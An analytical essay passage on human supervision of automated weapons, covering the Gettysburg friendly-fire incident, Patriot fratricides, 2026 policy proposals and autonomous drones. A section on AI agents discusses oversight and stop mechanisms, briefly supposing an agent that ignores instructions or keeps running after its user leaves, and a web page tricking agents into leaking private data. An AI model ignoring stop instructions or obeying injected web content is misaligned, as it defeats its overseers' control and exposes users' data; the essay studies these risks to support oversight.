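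The crew had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the strike group. Several sources of information had failed at the same time. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which also draws on the investigation, reports that the friend-or-foe system had been failing intermittently and that the sailors on duty did not know it was down. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. Observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft were already back.

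Investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, which means a person was in the loop. They called the decision "neither responsible nor prudent" because the captain could have understood and reduced the known problems. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. In a statement that Janes quotes, the Navy blamed too little integrated training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

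These causes fit Scharre's view that practice and organisation matter most, but they make the view harder to test. If a good record is taken as proof of good organisation and an accident as proof that organisation had got worse, no result could count against the view. A fair test would have to rate a crew's training before anything went wrong.

It is not clear that more automation would have helped on the *Gettysburg*, though Scharre thinks it might have on the *Vincennes*. The Navy found that the software fault affected friend-or-foe identification across the fleet, not just on the *Gettysburg*, and has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. An automatic system that relied on the same faulty identification could have fired at the same jets.

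The timing is also relevant to the reply to Heyns that a supervisor who misses the first error can still prevent the next. The two launches came within about a minute of each other. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. By then, an order could have protected only the third jet.

### Incidents in the 2026 war with Iran

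The war with Iran has produced several reports of friendly fire but little evidence about supervised weapons. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait at the start of March. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said that the cause was under investigation. But the Wall Street Journal soon reported that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. If so, the case concerns a pilot's identification of a target, not a ground-based system. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that another American aircraft was also responsible for the loss of an F-16 on 4 December.

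A Patriot may have been involved in an explosion that injured 32 people and damaged homes in Bahrain on 9 March. Bahrain and Washington blamed an Iranian drone. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, conclude with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor passed over the neighbourhood at the time, and they attribute most of the damage to its explosion. Even if they are right, their findings would not show whether the crew chose the wrong target or which mode the battery was in.

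### "Minimal but impossibly complex roles"

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) is the most thorough criticism of the idea that humans adequately control air defences. It catalogues the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examines four sets of failures: Flight 655, the Patriot fratricides, and the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Bode and Watts argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it, and ended up in "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator has little to do for most of a shift, and must then judge within seconds whether the output of a fast, complicated machine is correct.

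Bode and Watts also object that states, by defending these systems as acceptable and using them routinely, set a low standard for human control while diplomats are still debating what the standard should be. They argue that to be in real control, an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice.

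These conditions fit the accidents well. The lieutenant in Kuwait did not know about the classification fault and could not see what other radars saw. The tactical director was not thinking about what the launchers would do once ready. On the *Gettysburg*, the sailors on duty relied on an identification system without knowing it had failed. The conditions fit the *Vincennes* less well, because the machine's data were sound and the crew misread them.

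These cases are weaker evidence for the claim that control has become meaningless. Bode and Watts picked their four cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can show how supervision fails but not how often. Even Patriot's well-documented record yields no single error rate. Hawley counts two fratricides in eleven engagements, or 18 per cent. Scharre reports three in twelve, or 25 per cent, because he includes an incident in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar and the Patriot fired nothing. Two aircraft lost in the 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. None of these figures shows whether crews firing only by hand would have shot down fewer friendly aircraft, or how many Iraqi missiles they would have missed.

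Scharre had partly answered this criticism three years earlier, when he described the crew at Dahlgren destroying their own simulated missile in flight. He wrote that even after an automatic launch, they could "reassert human control over the engagement". But he does not think the power to intervene is always enough, and compares some forms of it to a driver's ability to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic. The demonstration proves only that a trained crew can abort quickly when their commander tells them to. Over the Red Sea, the two people in the jet were the first to recognise the mistake, when they saw the missile turn towards them.

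## How far the case carries to other weapons and to AI oversight

The Navy has let Aegis fire by itself for decades, so people sometimes ask what is new about weapons that hunt for targets alone. Scharre answered in an interview with Army AL&T, a US Army magazine, while he was writing *Army of None*. He said that to turn Aegis into that kind of weapon, the crew would have to set it to Auto-Special, point the ship at enemy territory and get off. Aegis and Patriot have had accidents, but the people beside them can take back control at once, which nobody could do with a robot that was out hunting targets.

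Scharre did not call such a robot illegal, but compared it to a hand grenade with a half-second fuse, which he said wouldn't be illegal but would be a bad idea. His abandoned ship has the same radar, computer and missiles as an ordinary one, but no crew and no defensive purpose. The crew matters to three of his conditions, because the weapon protects them, they supervise it and they can reach the switch. But the example removes the crew and changes the mission at the same time, so it does not show how much of the extra danger comes from each change.

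### How much harm a system can do before somebody stops it

Scharre (2016) explains the reasoning behind this comparison in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Risk combines the probability that a system does something its operator did not intend with the harm that follows. He uses "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on how destructive the weapon is, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to notice the fault and respond. Better testing can make a failure less likely without reducing the damage potential.

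He illustrates this with a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and hunts radars. If its software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, an operator who must approve each shot can stop the attacks after the first mistake, but a drone that needs no approval can keep attacking friendly radars until it runs out of missiles. A Harpy with the same fault would destroy one radar at most. A drone can also return to base, so a commander could send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting, and it could start a war if it needed no approval to fire.

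An invented example shows how the time and the number of systems combine. A faulty system attacks a wrong target every 10 seconds, and its operator takes 30 seconds to stop it:

30 s ÷ 10 s = 3 wrong engagements

If 100 identical systems develop the fault together, and each operator takes just as long:

100 × 3 = 300 wrong engagements

If 100 systems each carried 20 missiles and nobody could stop them, they would fire all 2,000 in error. Supervision prevents most of that harm, but the amount it prevents depends on how fast the systems fire. At one shot per second, each system would empty its magazine in 20 seconds, before a supervisor with the same 30-second delay could stop it.

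Scharre worries about shared faults because identical systems run identical software. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers at once when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, due to a fault that testing had missed. He thinks people are safer because thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake. That is less true when they all rely on the same machine. Supervisors who all see the same wrong identification are not independent checks on it, and Patriot crews in 2003 shared a habit of trusting their system.

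Even a low error rate can mean many mistakes in a large campaign. At one mistake per 10,000 encounters, a campaign with two million encounters between a weapon and friendly forces would produce 200 mistakes.

Scharre therefore prefers to keep a person in the loop wherever there is time. The example he favors is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds fired at bases. The computer tracks each round and marks out areas around friendly aircraft where the gun must not fire. An operator then checks that the target is real and the area is clear, and presses a button. Each engagement needs its own approval, so a single fault cannot run through a whole series of them. C-RAM also gives reason to doubt claims that an attack is too fast for human approval, because the Army kept the approval step even though mortar rounds leave very little time.

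### From the flash crash to a "flash war"

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Scharre uses this "flash crash" to extend his argument beyond weapons. The first official inquiry blamed a program that took 20 minutes to make a sale that would normally have taken several hours. In the inquiry's account, high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than people can react, then interacted with the selling program and drove prices down. Researchers have disputed that account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation that a regulator said had helped cause the crash. Scharre's argument depends only on the weaker claim that automated trading made the fall worse, which he finds in several of the competing analyses.

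Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too quickly. On one day in August 2015, price movements tripped more than 1,000 of them. The halts give people time to work out what is happening, though they do not prevent sudden falls.

Regulators can halt trading for everyone in a market, but in war, Scharre writes, there is no arbiter to call "time out". He fears a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can control it. This could happen even if each side's system followed its own rules correctly, because enemies do not show each other their software and so cannot test how their systems will interact. A supervisor could switch off one side's weapons, but the other side might keep firing.

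In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre connects this fear to air defence. He describes existing automated defences as a "very narrow domain" of machine control and expects that domain to grow. Eventually, swarms of thousands of drones might fight along an entire front while people watch like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in real time. He thinks competition could push militaries to fight this way even if they dislike the idea, because an enemy whose automated decisions are worse but faster may still have an advantage.

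Scharre thinks war on that scale is perhaps 30 or 40 years away. Missiles and aircraft take time to travel, so even an exchange of missiles would last hours. That weakens the comparison with the stock market, where a trade takes a fraction of a second. The comparison fits cyberspace much better, and he expects attackers and defenders there to hand control to machines far sooner.

### AI agents that act while a person watches

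In the 2016 report, Scharre compares weapons with self-driving cars, thermostats, nuclear power stations and trading programs. He wrote it before today's AI agents became widespread. These are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Applying his conditions to them therefore extends his argument. The resemblance is close because many agents can either ask before each action, which puts the user in the loop, or carry on while the user watches, which puts the user on the loop.

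Aegis officers write narrow rules in advance about which radar tracks the system may attack. A person usually gives an AI agent a goal in ordinary language and lets it choose the steps. The user can confine the agent to one folder, a list of commands or a spending limit, but a single permitted command may have many different effects. Agents are also harder to predict than Aegis. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) contrasts the fixed if-then rules of Aegis and Patriot with machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training and can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions. ARI is discussing weapons, but its argument applies equally to agents.

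Whether the supervisor can see an error depends on the task. An agent can leave a written record of its actions, which is easier to check than a radar track. But a long record takes time to read, and a harmful step may look routine. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open, because its indicator light had also failed. People reviewing AI output can also discover errors late. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes an AI-assisted intelligence report that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. The error was discovered only after American military aircraft had taken off.

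A user watching an AI agent draft a long document has minutes to stop it, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Making the agent wait for approval before it deletes something usually just slows the work. A ship that waits may be hit by a missile, which is the main reason for letting Aegis fire without approval. That reason is absent from most office work and programming, but it may apply in cyber defence, where waiting for a person could let an intruder spread through a network.

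An AI agent's actions are often easier to reverse than a weapon's. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can call back a burst from a Phalanx. Some of an agent's actions are permanent in practice, such as sending a confidential email or publishing a password. It would be sensible to let the agent make changes that are easy to undo and require approval for the rest, much as an Aegis captain can use different settings for missiles and aircraft.

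People often have weaker ways to stop an AI agent than an Aegis crew has to stop its weapons. The crew can turn a key that cuts the voltage to the weapons. A user can unplug an agent that runs on their own computer, but an agent on a company's servers may keep running after the user closes their laptop, and the stop button is itself software. The user can cancel the agent's passwords or its access to a bank account, which works even if the agent ignores instructions, as long as the user still controls those accounts. Scharre raises the same problem about weapons supervised from a distance, where an enemy who hacked the system might cause wrong attacks and block the operator from stopping them.

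His point about identical systems carries over most directly. Thousands of people may run agents on the same model, so a web page that tricks one agent into revealing private data could trick many others on the same day. Each user would see only one incident, but the company that runs the model is better placed to notice the pattern and stop every copy, much like a market regulator.

The trust that armed forces already place in automatic weapons is little reason to leave AI agents unattended. The comparison supports supervising agents without approving each action mainly where their actions are narrow, visible and easy to undo. How often users catch an agent's mistakes has to be measured in studies of users, because the record of air defence doesn't show it.

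### What 2026 policy does with the defensive exception

ARI proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

The Phalanx calculation shows why ARI needs that exemption. A missile travelling at 1,200 kilometres per hour covers about 1.7 kilometres during a five-second delay, which would use up 30 per cent of the 16.5 seconds between detection and impact. A faster missile would leave even less time.

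ARI bases the figure on research into how quickly people understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. But it also argues that when Patriot crews had ten seconds or less, the difference between manual and automatic mode became meaningless. If so, five seconds would often produce approval in form only. ARI accepts that people also need training and a display that shows the basis for the machine's recommendation.

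A second tension in the proposal is that ARI, drawing on Bode and Watts, argues that decades of automated air defence have made a smaller human role seem normal, yet it exempts those defences from its rule. The exemption is defensible if a delay would lead to deaths, but its scope then depends on what counts as "time-critical". A military wanting to avoid the five-second rule would have good reason to describe a new weapon as defensive and time-critical.

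The United Nations has not yet settled whether rules on autonomous weapons will exempt supervised air defences. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules could therefore be binding or optional. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content is still unclear. Because the convention works by consensus, countries that operate supervised air defences can block a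 text that does not exempt them.

### Can the exception stay narrow?

The argument for keeping the exception is still that people cannot approve every shot in a saturation attack. Scharre expects larger and better-coordinated attacks to increase the need for automatic defence.

The same expectation is the best argument that the exception will widen. Scharre observed in 2016 that a person and a computer playing chess together could beat either alone, but that the person added nothing when a player had only 30 to 60 seconds for each move. He compared those fast games with saturation attacks, and expected that people would need more time to be useful as computers improved. If the same is true of weapons, more and more situations will count as too fast for human approval, even if nobody changes the rule. In 2023 the Pentagon already widened its own exemption in a different way, by extending it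 to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles.

Scharre argues, however, that many future weapons could still wait for human approval without losing much time, and that supervision remains possible wherever communications work. He sees little military use for weapons that fire at people automatically, because attackers on foot move slowly enough for a defender to approve each target.

Fully autonomous drones in Ukraine test whether those limits hold. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article calling for a treaty, describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten drones used AI to identify targets and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. The drones attacked people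 without human supervision, so they failed those two conditions regardless of the attack's speed.

The defensive exception did not necessarily lead to the Bakhmut attack. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre gives two compelling reasons to take people out of the loop: speed, as in missile defence, and unreliable communication, for example when an enemy jams the link to an aircraft. Castellanos-Jankiewicz likewise associates drones that fly without pilot input with jamming behind enemy lines. A military can adopt full autonomy because of jamming without ever claiming to defend a ship against missiles, so keeping the defensive exception narrow would not prevent it from doing so.

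The 2016 report has a more relevant safeguard. Scharre distinguishes uncrewed vehicles by what they do when they lose contact. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved, a "fail-dangerous" one may also defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds. Requiring vehicles to be fail-safe would rule out a drone that searches an area for soldiers after losing contact.

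The fail-safe rule might not have prevented the second incident that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a filling station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators chose a category of target, not a victim. But if they had chosen that particular station, Scharre and Horowitz would call the drone semi-autonomous, and it would have met the rule.
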